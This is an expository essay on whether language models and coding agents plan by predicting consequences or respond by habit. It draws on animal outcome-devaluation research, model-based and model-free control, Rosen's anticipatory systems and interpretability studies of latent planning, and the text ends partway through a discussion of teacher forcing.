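# Whether language models plan with internal predictive models or respond by habit

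## Habit, planning and how a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting its output to tools, so that a computer runs the commands the model writes and returns the results as more text. For example, an agent might edit a software project and then run its test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software still works, before committing the change (recording it in the project's history).

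A coding agent may run the tests before committing because it internally represents what would follow from committing broken code, such as a failed build and an hour of repairs. Or it may run them because editing, testing and committing came in that order in most of the material it learned from, so finishing an edit now triggers the test command. The behaviour looks the same either way. But suppose the user says that the project is a throwaway copy nobody will run, and that the tests take three hours. A system that works out consequences now has a reason to skip the tests, while one that responds by habit will tend to run them anyway. This comparison can mislead, because the training material also includes programmers who skip tests on throwaway projects, so a system responding by habit might skip them too.

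Researchers in several fields have made similar distinctions using different terms. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called a system anticipatory if it contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to that model's predictions. Psychologists contrast goal-directed action with habit, and computer scientists contrast model-based with model-free control. These terms overlap, but the animal research shows that treating them as synonyms causes problems.

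### How the text comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. To produce one token, the model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model therefore produces the command that launches the test suite as a handful of tokens, with one pass through the layers for each.

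A hidden state can in principle carry information about words that are still to come, and later positions can use information from hidden states at earlier ones. If the model plans without writing the plan down (latent planning), the plan must be in these hidden states, because this procedure has no separate place for one.

Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern what each layer does. In pretraining, the model receives large amounts of text and predicts the next token at every position, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that came next a higher probability. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the token choices in well-rated attempts more likely. The score may come from a second program that imitates human ratings,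 or from an automatic check such as whether the code runs. If an agent's attempts scored better when it tested before committing, training will make it test more often, regardless of what happened inside the network during those attempts.

A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can still pick up a pattern within a conversation because the earlier turns are part of the text it continues.

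Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This extends what a model can compute, since each written token becomes input to further passes through the layers. An agent might write that a failing test would block the release, and then run the tests. That sentence may have contributed to the decision to run them. But if such explanations usually precede test commands in the training material, the agent may have written it out of habit and could have run the tests without it.

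For this reason, some researchers examine the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states, for instance whether the agent will run the tests three steps from now. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In an intervention, researchers delete, replace or add to hidden states during a run. If the output then shifts as they predicted, it depended on what they changed.

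### Goal-directed action and habit in animals

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, when they studied animals, which cannot report their reasons. A hungry rat may press a lever in order to get food, or the lever and the chamber may simply have come to trigger the pressing. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes goal-directed action as the joint product of a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. If either is removed, the action should stop. With a habit, the surroundings trigger the response because of past repetition or reward, and the response persists when the animal no longer wants what it brings.

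The standard test for telling habit from planning comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for either sugar or grain pellets, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats a stomach upset after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the experimenters put the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

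Pressing the lever in the last phase produced no pellets. Had pellets arrived, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, any drop in pressing has to come from combining what they learned earlier about the lever with a dislike they acquired elsewhere. The control group was needed because illness might make a rat press less in general. Both groups had been ill, and when Adams and Dickinson later used each food to retrain the animals, the two aversions proved about equally strong.

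In this procedure, called outcome devaluation, rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Psychologists take that persistence as the mark of a habit.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of practice. Attempts before Adams and Dickinson's to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats had all failed, and Perez and Dickinson attribute the failures to the schedule. Those experiments used interval schedules, on which a new reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster soon stops earning more rewards. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a reward. When Dickinson and colleagues compared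 the schedules in 1983 and matched the chance of reward per press, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. But interval training did not always produce habits. Rats that learned to choose between two levers with different rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when the test offered a single lever.

Sensitivity to devaluation does not always start high and decline with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training and found sensitivity only in the 8-day group.

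Researchers have found it hard to shift people from goal-directed action to habit. De Wit and colleagues tried five times. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks. After 6 training trials for some and 99 for others, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students who had trained longer were no more likely to keep pressing for the safe wrist. A later experiment with a phone app, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did find more habit after longer training, although the more engaged participants, who had practised and earned more, were also more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, still describe the transition as difficult to replicate in people.

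The test is also ambiguous. As de Wit and colleagues point out, someone who fails to adjust after devaluation may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. An experimenter can run the same test on a language model by changing the reward for an established response, but the result is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that keeps running a pointless test suite may be following a routine, or it may have tried to work out the consequences and failed to take the user's remark into account.

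Fluency is also a poor guide to whether an action is habitual. Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. By an overall measure, both groups still performed the sequence in a goal-directed way. A practised response can therefore be fluent and still depend on its outcome, so an agent's issuing the test command at once, with no written deliberation, does not show that it acts from habit.

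### Model-based and model-free control

Model-based control means choosing an action by working out its likely outcomes from a predictive model, an internal representation from which one can derive later states or the effects of actions. Computer scientists also call this a world model. Model-free control means choosing by a stored value learned from past reward, without working out outcomes. (The "model" in both terms is a model of the environment. A language model might choose in either way.)

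*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes model-based control as slow but able to find good actions in situations the agent has never met. Model-free control is fast but needs prior experience. Looking further ahead quickly becomes harder, because K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences. Four options over ten steps give more than a million.

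Researchers had good reason to match these terms to the psychologists' pair. A stored value for lever pressing stays high until the rat presses and gets a disappointing result, so a purely model-free rat should keep pressing after devaluation, as the overtrained rats did. A model-based rat can combine "pressing brings pellets" with "pellets make me ill" and stop immediately. Many authors came to use "habitual" and "model-free" interchangeably.

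Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue that habits should not be equated with model-free learning, because a model-free system still prefers actions because they were rewarded. On an older view of habit, repeating an action strengthens it, whether or not a reward follows. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model on this principle. Its habits persisted after the reward was devalued and after the link between action and reward was broken, much as they do in overtrained animals, although the habit component stored no values.

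One of the group's simulations separates the effects of value and repetition. For 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was; then the two swapped. The goal-directed component soon assigned B the higher value. The habit component kept favouring A long after the swap, until the agent had consistently chosen B, because it tracked only the agent's past choices. Some evidence from people fits this. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, a modelling study of practised action sequences, found that habit strength varied with the number of past repetitions.

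Brain evidence supports the same view. Miller and colleagues note that goal-directed and habitual behaviour depend on separable circuits, whereas model-based and model-free learning recruit largely overlapping ones, mostly in regions associated with goal-directed behaviour. They therefore class both kinds of learning as goal-directed and treat habit as separate. In an exploratory analysis, the phone-app experiment found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. This result is suggestive at most, and the reclassification remains contested. In *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) stress the similarity between the two accounts, in both of which past reward outweighs current goals. They also report that some contributors think both processes contribute to everyday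 habits.

O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing* that a model-free system can in principle receive the current goal as part of its input. A rat with one stored value for pressing a lever when hungry and a lower one for pressing it when full would press less after a large meal, without predicting anything. A language model's input routinely includes its instructions. If the agent skips the tests after reading that the project is a throwaway copy, it may have worked out that a failure would do no harm, or it may have learned how people behave when they read the word "throwaway". A change in behaviour that follows a change in the goal is therefore weaker evidence of a predictive model than it first appears, at least where training covered similar changes.

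The distinction between learning by repetition and learning from reward applies loosely to the training of language models. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce the continuations that occurred in its training text, without any reward, which is closer to forming a habit by repetition. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that scored well more likely, which resembles learning a model-free value from past rewards, although the trained network need not store such a value.

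### Training history and present control

Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to tell whether it now plans or acts by habit. A training procedure can reward outputs without any look ahead and still produce a network that looks ahead, if doing so yields better outputs. A system that starts by planning can also come to act by routine. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation by Friston and colleagues in which an agent seeks a reward in one of two arms of a maze, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which arm holds it. At first the agent is uncertain where the reward is, so it goes to the cue before choosing an arm. After about 20 trials it has become confident and heads directly for the reward. It also learns the regularities in its own movements, which are enough to run a simpler controller that needs no predictive model and does not respond to devaluation.

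Visiting the cue is similar to running a test suite, since both take time and provide information. The programmers whose work appears in the training material presumably had reasons to run their tests, but a model could learn the sequence of actions without the reasons. It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether it has learned both. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that sophisticated model-free learning can produce choices that look model-based, and that planning from wrong assumptions about a task can look model-free.

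Control can also be mixed, so it is useful to ask how much of a behaviour depends on predicted outcomes, at which step, and under what conditions. Dickinson wrote in 2016, in a passage that appears in the course slides *minor action puzzle*, that some lever pressing in the early experiments had persisted after devaluation, and that he and Adams had suspected it was habitual. Responses in the same animal can also differ in whether they depend on the reward's value. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports that extensively trained mice kept pressing the lever after the reward lost its value, while their licking and their checking for food still depended on its value.

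Planning may stop once an agent chooses to start a sequence of actions. Melnikoff and colleagues use the example of making tea to summarise a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli. A person chooses to make tea because they want some, and then each step triggers the next, from teabag to hot water to cup. Similarly, a coding agent might decide to finish a task and then run through editing, testing and committing as one unit.

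A person can also combine planning and habit by simulating the next few steps and relying on stored values for everything beyond them, which keeps the number of sequences to simulate manageable. Kuperwajs and colleagues call this scheme plan-until-habit. An agent that chose this way might work out that a failed test would block the commit, and then use a learned preference to judge whatever comes after.

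## What makes a system anticipatory

The devaluation test shows whether a response depends on its outcome, but not what inside the animal produces that dependence. Robert Rosen proposed an answer for living things in general in *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012; first edition 1985). Organisms plainly prepare for events that have not happened. Scientists had nevertheless excluded anticipatory systems because, taken strictly, their present changes would depend on the future, and a cause cannot come after its effect. In Rosen's account, an organism predicts the event from information it has already received, and this prediction affects what it does next. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, concludes that such systems do not violate causality.

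### Rosen's definition, clause by clause

The definition given earlier, of a system that changes its present state according to the predictions of a model it contains, has three parts.

The first requirement for an anticipatory system is a model. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) illustrates Rosen's idea of a model with a baseball in flight. Someone encodes the ball's initial state as numbers, applies Newtonian mechanics to them, and decodes the result as a landing place and time. The calculation models the flight because it gives the same result as the physical process. Rosen deliberately set aside how a system gets its model and whether the model is accurate, so a coding agent that wrongly expects a command to succeed could still be anticipating.

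The model also has to produce its predictions before the predicted events happen. A simulation of tomorrow's weather that takes two days to run can't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. In a language model, a prediction can influence a token only if the network has computed it by the end of the pass that produces that token.

Finally, the prediction has to change what the system does in the present. A weather station may have a predictive model that computes accurate forecasts, but if it only stores them, they don't affect its behaviour. This condition is the hardest to establish for a language model, because a network can contain information about the future that plays no part in its choices.

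### A thermostat and a heater with a forecast

Suppose a house has underfloor heating that takes two hours to warm a room. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees. If a cold front arrives at 6 p.m., the heating starts shortly afterwards and the room stays cold until after 8. A second controller uses the weather forecast and a simple model of how fast the house gains and loses heat. It calculates that the room would drop below 20 degrees soon after 6, so it starts the heating at 4, while the room is still warm. In a 1986 review, which Mihai Nadin quotes in the second edition of Rosen's book, Eric Minch distinguished reactive control, which corrects an existing deviation, from anticipatory control, which prevents a predicted one.

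Someone might instead set a timer to start the heating at four every winter afternoon, because the evenings usually turn cold. On most days the timer does the same thing as the forecast controller. But if the weather service announces at three o'clock that the front will not arrive until midnight, the forecast controller waits until ten, while the timer still starts at four. Acting before an event is therefore poor evidence of a predictive model, and it is better evidence if the action changes when the prediction does.

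It can also be unclear where the predictive model is. If the second controller had no model of the house, only a rule to start two hours before any cold front in the forecast, the weather service would be doing the predicting. The definition would then apply only if the service counted as part of the system. Similarly, if a user warns a coding agent that a commit will break the build and the agent then runs the tests, it may be relying on the user's prediction rather than making its own.

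### How much the definition takes in

Rosen argued that much, if not most, biological behaviour depends on predictive models, from molecules to whole organisms, and that political and social activity does too. His daughter Judith Rosen goes further in her preface to the second edition and attributes all instinctive behaviour to such models. She cites the mistakes organisms make as evidence. Native plants in western New York begin to go dormant in August, prompted by cues such as shortening days, but plants from warmer climates keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. Growers get lilies to flower for Easter by imitating the conditions that normally precede flowering. She concludes that the plants contain models, which give wrong predictions in a new environment or when people imitate the usual cues.

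However, the plant would make the same mistakes if day length simply triggered a response that had served its ancestors well. The examples show that the plant depends on a cue, but not that anything in it represents the coming winter. If responding to a cue counts as using a predictive model, then so does acting from habit, and the distinction between planning and habit disappears. To keep the distinction, one has to define "model" more narrowly, as a representation that is separate from the response and can be used to derive later states.

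Rosen's own view may have been narrower than his definition in another way. Nadin writes that Rosen would have denied that anticipation can be found in computation at all. But the definition does not mention what the system is made of, so one can ask whether a program meets it without settling that dispute.

### Kinds of anticipation

Researchers who build learning machines needed finer distinctions. *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (Butz, Sigaud and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of anticipation, following earlier work by Butz, Sigaud and Pierre Gérard.

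Implicit anticipation needs no representation of the future. A reactive system has it when evolution or a designer has shaped the system so well that it behaves as if it foresaw the consequences, as the timer does on an ordinary winter day. In payoff anticipation, the system predicts how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest prediction. Butz and colleagues give model-free reinforcement learning as the example, so a system can count as explicitly anticipatory in their scheme without representing any outcome beyond the reward.

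Sensory anticipation uses predictions to improve perception. The system compares what it expected with what it sensed, and a large difference can direct attention or speed up learning. In state anticipation, the kind closest to model-based control, predictions of future states directly influence the choice of action.

A 1930 experiment on rats helps to separate state anticipation from payoff anticipation. *Anticipations Control Behavior* (Butz and Hoffmann, 2002) describes how Tolman and Honzik let two groups of rats explore a maze, one with food at the end and one without. When the experimenters later put food there for the second group too, those rats started moving to the end faster. They had no earlier reward there from which to learn a payoff, so Butz and Hoffmann conclude that they had formed a predictive model of the maze and could use it once there was food to reach. Experiments of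 this type have drawn several critiques, and Butz and Hoffmann find devaluation experiments more convincing.

A system can anticipate future states without comparing many possible futures. In what Butz and colleagues call preventive state anticipation, the system simulates only what would happen if it carried on as usual, and changes course if the result looks bad. Because it follows only one sequence, the computation grows linearly with how far ahead it looks, rather than exponentially as in a full search. A coding agent could work this way by following its routine until it predicted a failed build. It would look habitual most of the time, so a test on ordinary tasks might miss the prediction.

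A further difficulty is that a system may act on the results of earlier simulation. Some learning programs, such as Dyna-Q, use a predictive model to generate imagined experience and then update their stored action values from it. When such a program later acts on those values, it need not simulate anything, though its behaviour reflects the earlier simulation. Butz and colleagues note that observers often cannot tell this from planning on the spot by behaviour alone.

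### Anticipation without a model

Some systems anticipate events without an internal model. The systems theorist Daniel Dubois calls anticipation weak if the system predicts the future from a model, and strong if the anticipation comes from the system's own dynamics. The labels do not refer to how well the system anticipates.

Stepp and Turvey illustrate the distinction with a baseball outfielder catching a fly ball. The fielder could estimate the landing point and run there, which would be weak anticipation. Or the fielder could run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should move back; if it slows down, the fielder should run in. By following this rule, the fielder gets to the ball in time to catch it without estimating where it will land.

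Their other example involves two coupled lasers and no organism. A transmitter receives its own output back after a delay τ, and a receiver gets the transmitter's output with almost no delay. If x is the state of the transmitter and y that of the receiver, the equations are

dx/dt = −a·x(t) − b·sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −a·y(t) − b·sin x(t)

The transmitter responds at time t to its own state at t − τ, while the receiver responds to the transmitter's state immediately, so the receiver reaches each state τ earlier. Substituting y(t) = x(t + τ) into the second equation gives the first equation shifted by τ, which confirms this. If the receiver starts in some other state, the difference between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks as e^(−at), for positive a. Stepp and Turvey reproduce measurements from real lasers in which the receiver's intensity ran ahead of the transmitter's. The receiver does this without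 a model of the transmitter, because its present input is what will drive the transmitter τ later.

Rosen and his critics agree that anticipation is everywhere in biology, even in single cells. Rosen inferred that predictive models must be everywhere too, while Stepp and Turvey infer that much anticipation must work without them. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, also prefers strong anticipation, because it can explain forward-looking behaviour in animals that few people would credit with models of themselves. Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, treats strong anticipation as the basic form and internal models as supplementary, and disagrees with Pezzulo and Grush, who emphasise models.

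This dispute also applies to language-model agents. An agent can run the tests, read the first error, fix it and run the tests again until no errors remain. It may reach a working program much as the fielder reaches the ball, by responding to feedback at each step, without representing the finished program or the effect of any fix. Success on a long task with frequent feedback is therefore weak evidence of a predictive model. A task that makes the agent commit to a course of action before it gets feedback is a better test.

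### What a language model might predict

On a loose reading, a language model meets Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system because it was trained to predict text, its network contains what it learned for that purpose, and its output follows from its predictions. Phone autocomplete meets it too. Read this way, the definition can't distinguish planning from habit, because a model computes a probability for the next token in either case.

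The loose reading treats predictions about different things as the same. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, usually one that someone else wrote. When the trained model generates text, this prediction becomes its action. If an agent gives a test command a probability of 90 per cent after an edit, that figure may reflect only what programmers tend to do at that point, without any prediction of what the tests would find. In the same sense, a rat with a strong habit could be said to "predict" its own lever press.

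A language model may also predict its own later output. For example, a model writing a couplet might represent the rhyme word at the end of the second line before it writes the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?*, a paper on rhyming and question answering, calls this implicit planning, in which the model selects the next token in preparation for a later one that it predicts. Such a prediction resembles an intention, because the model can help make it come true. The ability to predict its own output is not enough to make a model anticipatory, because it might forecast its answers correctly when researchers ask it to and still not use such forecasts when it chooses its words.

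If a model predicts the effects of an action, such as whether the tests will pass or how the user will react, it cannot make the prediction true by what it writes next. For example, an agent that expects a commit to go through is wrong if the computer returns an error.

Text prediction can teach a model a lot about the effects of actions. Training material includes logs in which results follow commands, so a model may learn that opening a file fails after someone has deleted its folder. But it can make that prediction when the deletion is already in the text it is reading. To use this knowledge in choosing a command, the model would have to compute the likely result before writing the command, and write a different one because of that result. The good regulator theorem concerns whether a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, but this and similar theoretical results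 leave open whether a network uses such a model when choosing.

A model that predicts the next token accurately could thus be either planning or responding by habit. It looks ahead if it uses predictions about its own later output, or about the effects of its actions, to choose what it writes now. These two kinds of prediction need separate evidence, because a model that prepares for a rhyme may be unable to foresee what a command will do to a database.

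### Axes of planning

A language model that looks ahead may do so to very different degrees. Planning can vary in at least five ways, which the coding agent illustrates.

| Axis | What varies | Two contrasting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | How far ahead the representation reaches | The next command; a release next week |
| Specificity | How detailed the representation is | "Something will break"; the name of the test that will fail |
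| Options | How many possible futures the model holds | Committing; committing, testing first or asking the user |
| Dependence | How far later steps constrain earlier ones | Unrelated spelling fixes; a database change that three other edits rely on |
| Consistency | Whether the model keeps to a plan or decides afresh | One strategy throughout; a new choice after each result |

A result on one axis is weak evidence about the others. A model that has settled on a rhyme word has a very specific representation, but that representation reaches only one line ahead and few steps depend on it. A model could also have a rough idea of a whole essay without representing any particular sentence in it. The claims that a model "plans" and that it "does not plan" can therefore both be accurate if they refer to different axes.

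Greater consistency or a larger number of options is not always stronger evidence of planning. A habit can be perfectly consistent, and an agent that works out consequences should abandon its plan when a test result shows that the plan will fail. A model may assign sizeable probabilities to three different commands merely because programmers vary in what they do next, so holding several options is more informative if the model also compares where they lead.

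### What evidence has to show

Animal psychology offers a precedent for how to prove that a system is anticipatory. Butz and Hoffmann discuss a 1985 experiment in which Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on two actions with different rewards, for instance pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. When the experimenters devalued one reward, the rats came to prefer the action that had earned the other. Butz and Hoffmann conclude that the rats had learned which action led to which outcome, and that this knowledge transferred the outcome's new value to the action and influenced their choice.

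In a second experiment, in 1990, a noise or a light signalled which action would bring which food. During the noise, the lever brought pellets and the chain brought sugar; during the light, the foods were swapped. After the experimenters devalued the sugar, the rats preferred the lever during the noise and the chain during the light. Neither action was better overall, so a general dislike of one action cannot explain the result.

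For a language model, the corresponding evidence must first show that the model represents something that comes later, such as a word it has yet to write or the result of a command it has yet to issue. A probe can provide evidence of this, as long as the information it detects is not just another description of the text so far. For example, if every edit in a data set leads to a test run, a probe that detects edits will also "predict" test runs.

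The network must also use the representation when it chooses an action. An agent may decide to run the tests out of routine and only then represent their likely result. The representation would be accurate but would have had no influence on the choice. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states before the choice, or find a situation in which the routine and the predicted result favour different actions.

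Lastly, changing the representation has to change what the model does now, in a way that fits the new content. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* include this in their definitions of latent planning, which require the representation of a later word to shape the text before it as well as produce the word. The same standard can apply to actions. Suppose researchers find a hidden state that represents a failed build and replace it with one that represents a successful build. If the agent then writes gibberish, they have shown only that they damaged something the network needed. If it commits without running the tests and otherwise behaves as before, they have much better reason to think it had been running the tests because it predicted a failure.

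## What training and theorems lead one to expect

Pretraining scores a language model on one token at a time, but it lowers the total error over all positions, and later positions can use the hidden states of earlier ones. If the hidden state at position 10 contains something that improves the prediction at position 15, training will strengthen whatever produced it. Next-token training can therefore reward preparation for later tokens, though such preparation is not always planning.

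### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways a hidden state can come to help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information useful only for predicting later tokens, using capacity that could have improved the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps the present prediction also happens to help later ones. For example, a model may detect that a file contains Python code because this helps it predict the next token, and the same information then improves its predictions for every later line.

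Researchers measured pre-caching by removing the incentive for it. In ordinary training, an error at position 15 also changes how the network computes the hidden state at position 10. In myopic training, position 15 can still use that earlier hidden state, but its errors no longer influence how the network learns to compute it. Later positions can still reuse information that helped with earlier predictions (breadcrumbs), but training no longer rewards computing information just for later use (pre-caching). If the network predicts worse than one with ordinary training, the difference (the myopia gap) shows how much pre-caching helps.

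They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. A two-layer network reads random numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, each with a switch z(n) that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. At each position it has to output

y(n) = z(n)·[sin 10x(n−1) + … + sin 10x(n−10)] + (1 − z(n))·x(n)

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is hard for such a small network to compute all at once. The network does better if it computes and stores each number's sine when the number arrives, even though the answer at that step never depends on that sine.

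The networks with ordinary training did this. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because they were linear and a number in this task has almost no linear correlation with its sine. Their error was below 0.1 on these networks and between 0.97 and 1.26 on the myopic ones. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. The contrast held even at p = 0.01, when a given sine had only about a one-in-ten chance of being needed for any later answer.

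On ordinary text, the gap between the ordinary and myopic models was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters (weights). The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic model and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier positions. The myopic model thus kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any incentive to pre-cache.

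In Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million model upwards. For these tests, the researchers gave existing models further training instead of training new ones from scratch. Those models could already have learned to pre-cache, so the results are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 figures. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, though later interventions on hidden states suggest that latent planning grows with scale.

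The myopia gap is an imperfect measure of planning. A network can pre-cache without predicting anything about the future, as in the sine task, where it computes a function of a number it has already read. It can also plan without pre-caching. Poets choose the words of a line partly to lead up to the rhyme, so a model can predict those words better if it represents the likely rhyme word. Because that representation helps with the current token, even myopic training would encourage it. A small gap is therefore not evidence against backward planning, in which a later word shapes the words before it.

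### What a perfect next-token predictor would do

Suppose the next word after "She peeled" is either "a" or "an". To give "an" the right probability, a model has to add up the probabilities of every continuation that starts with "an", such as "an orange" and "an old potato". Correct next-token probabilities therefore reflect what comes later.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, turn this observation into an exact equivalence. An autoregressive model scores one token at a time, as language models do. An energy-based model scores whole responses and makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Let r(s, y) be the part of the score that comes from adding token y to text s. The two models give every response the same probability if the autoregressive model scores each token, other than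 the one that ends the response, by

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′)

Here s + y is the text s with the token y added, and the sum is over all tokens y′ that could come next. V summarizes everything that could follow a text in a single number.

A two-token response shows the effect. Exponentiating the scores gives weights that multiply. Suppose that token A has weight 2 as a first token and B has weight 1, while the possible second tokens have a total weight of 2 after A and 8 after B. Based only on the first-token weights, A would have a probability of 2/3. But the responses that start with A have a total weight of 2 × 2 = 4 and those that start with B have 1 × 8 = 8, so the correct probability of A is 4/12 = 1/3.

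Computing V directly requires summing over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Training avoids this sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that next-token models and models of whole responses have the same lowest possible error on a set of examples, and that the best next-token model implicitly contains the correct V. In tests with vocabularies and lengths small enough for exact calculation, both kinds of model reached the same error.

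The equivalence extends to a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers and penalises departures from the pretrained model. In the ideal result, each whole answer's probability is proportional to its pretrained probability times the exponential of its score. A language model that reached this ideal would choose its first token partly by the scores of the answers that begin with it.

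The proof assumes that the network can represent any function and that training finds the best one. Real networks have to estimate V from the preceding text alone, and they make errors. If a model's scores are wrong by at most ε at every step, its distribution diverges from the ideal one by at most 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens, so the bound loosens as responses get longer.

Even a perfect predictor need not plan in the sense of model-based control. V measures how much probability or reward lies ahead, but does not specify the tokens that lead to it. The proof would also apply to a huge table of the right scores for every text and next token, and a program that used this table to pick tokens would be choosing by stored values. The equivalence shows that a perfect predictor's choices take later tokens into account, but not that the predictor works out those tokens when it chooses.

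### Why a model might start badly

Models often appear to plan less far ahead than this ideal would. Probes tend to find much more information about the next few tokens than about distant ones. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose that models plan whole responses but start from a poor plan and revise it.

In one Bayesian account of how language models plan, the probability of a planned response, given a prompt, is proportional to how well that response would explain the prompt, times how common such responses are in general. A prompt written by a person differs from text the model would produce itself, so it leaves many responses plausible, and the model relies more on how common each one is. As the model writes, its own words make the context more familiar and narrow the options, and the plan shifts towards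 responses that fit the prompt. If this is right, plans should become more stable as a response goes on, and early biases should fade.

The first experiment tested stability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, two small open models, each produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Yan and colleagues then used regression to predict later guesses from the models' hidden states. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions of the third guess ahead improved over the course of the sequence, until the hidden states accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

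Either a more stable plan or repetition would produce this pattern. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads language models into loops. If the guesses began to repeat, one could predict the third guess ahead from the hidden states just because they contained the guesses already written. Without an intervention, one can't tell whether the models used this information as a plan.

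In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and asked them to continue the series with 64 more. They used seven such distributions, with means from −50 to 50, and did not tell the models what kind of distribution the numbers came from. They then showed each model only the 64 numbers it had produced and asked it to continue again. On their account, the second continuation should start with less bias, because the model is now reading its own text.

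The models' first numbers did tend to be too low, and later ones moved towards the right mean. The evidence that self-written text reduces this bias is mixed. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91 after the original samples and 9.39 after its own. At means of 30 and −30, however, Llama's first number was further from the true mean after its own samples. For Qwen, the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant at any of the seven means.

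Yan and colleagues interpret the later correction as a sign that the models could have given the right response from the start. A simpler explanation, which requires no plan, is that a model starts from a learned default and then increasingly imitates the numbers in its context. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently with free text than with lists of numbers.

### When training teaches a shortcut

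A familiar argument against planning in language models is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a more than 85 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this shows only that a model may fail to carry out a plan, which a program that checks the answer and backtracks might fix. They are more concerned that training may never teach the model to plan.

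Their argument starts from teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each next one. Suppose that three paths lead out from point 4 on a map:

- 4 → 9 → 2 → 6
- 4 → 1 → 8 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 7 → 0

The model receives the nine links in random order and has to write the path from 4 to 3. The answer is 4, 1, 8, 3. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 8 leads to 3, only 1 leads to 8, and only 4 leads to 1.

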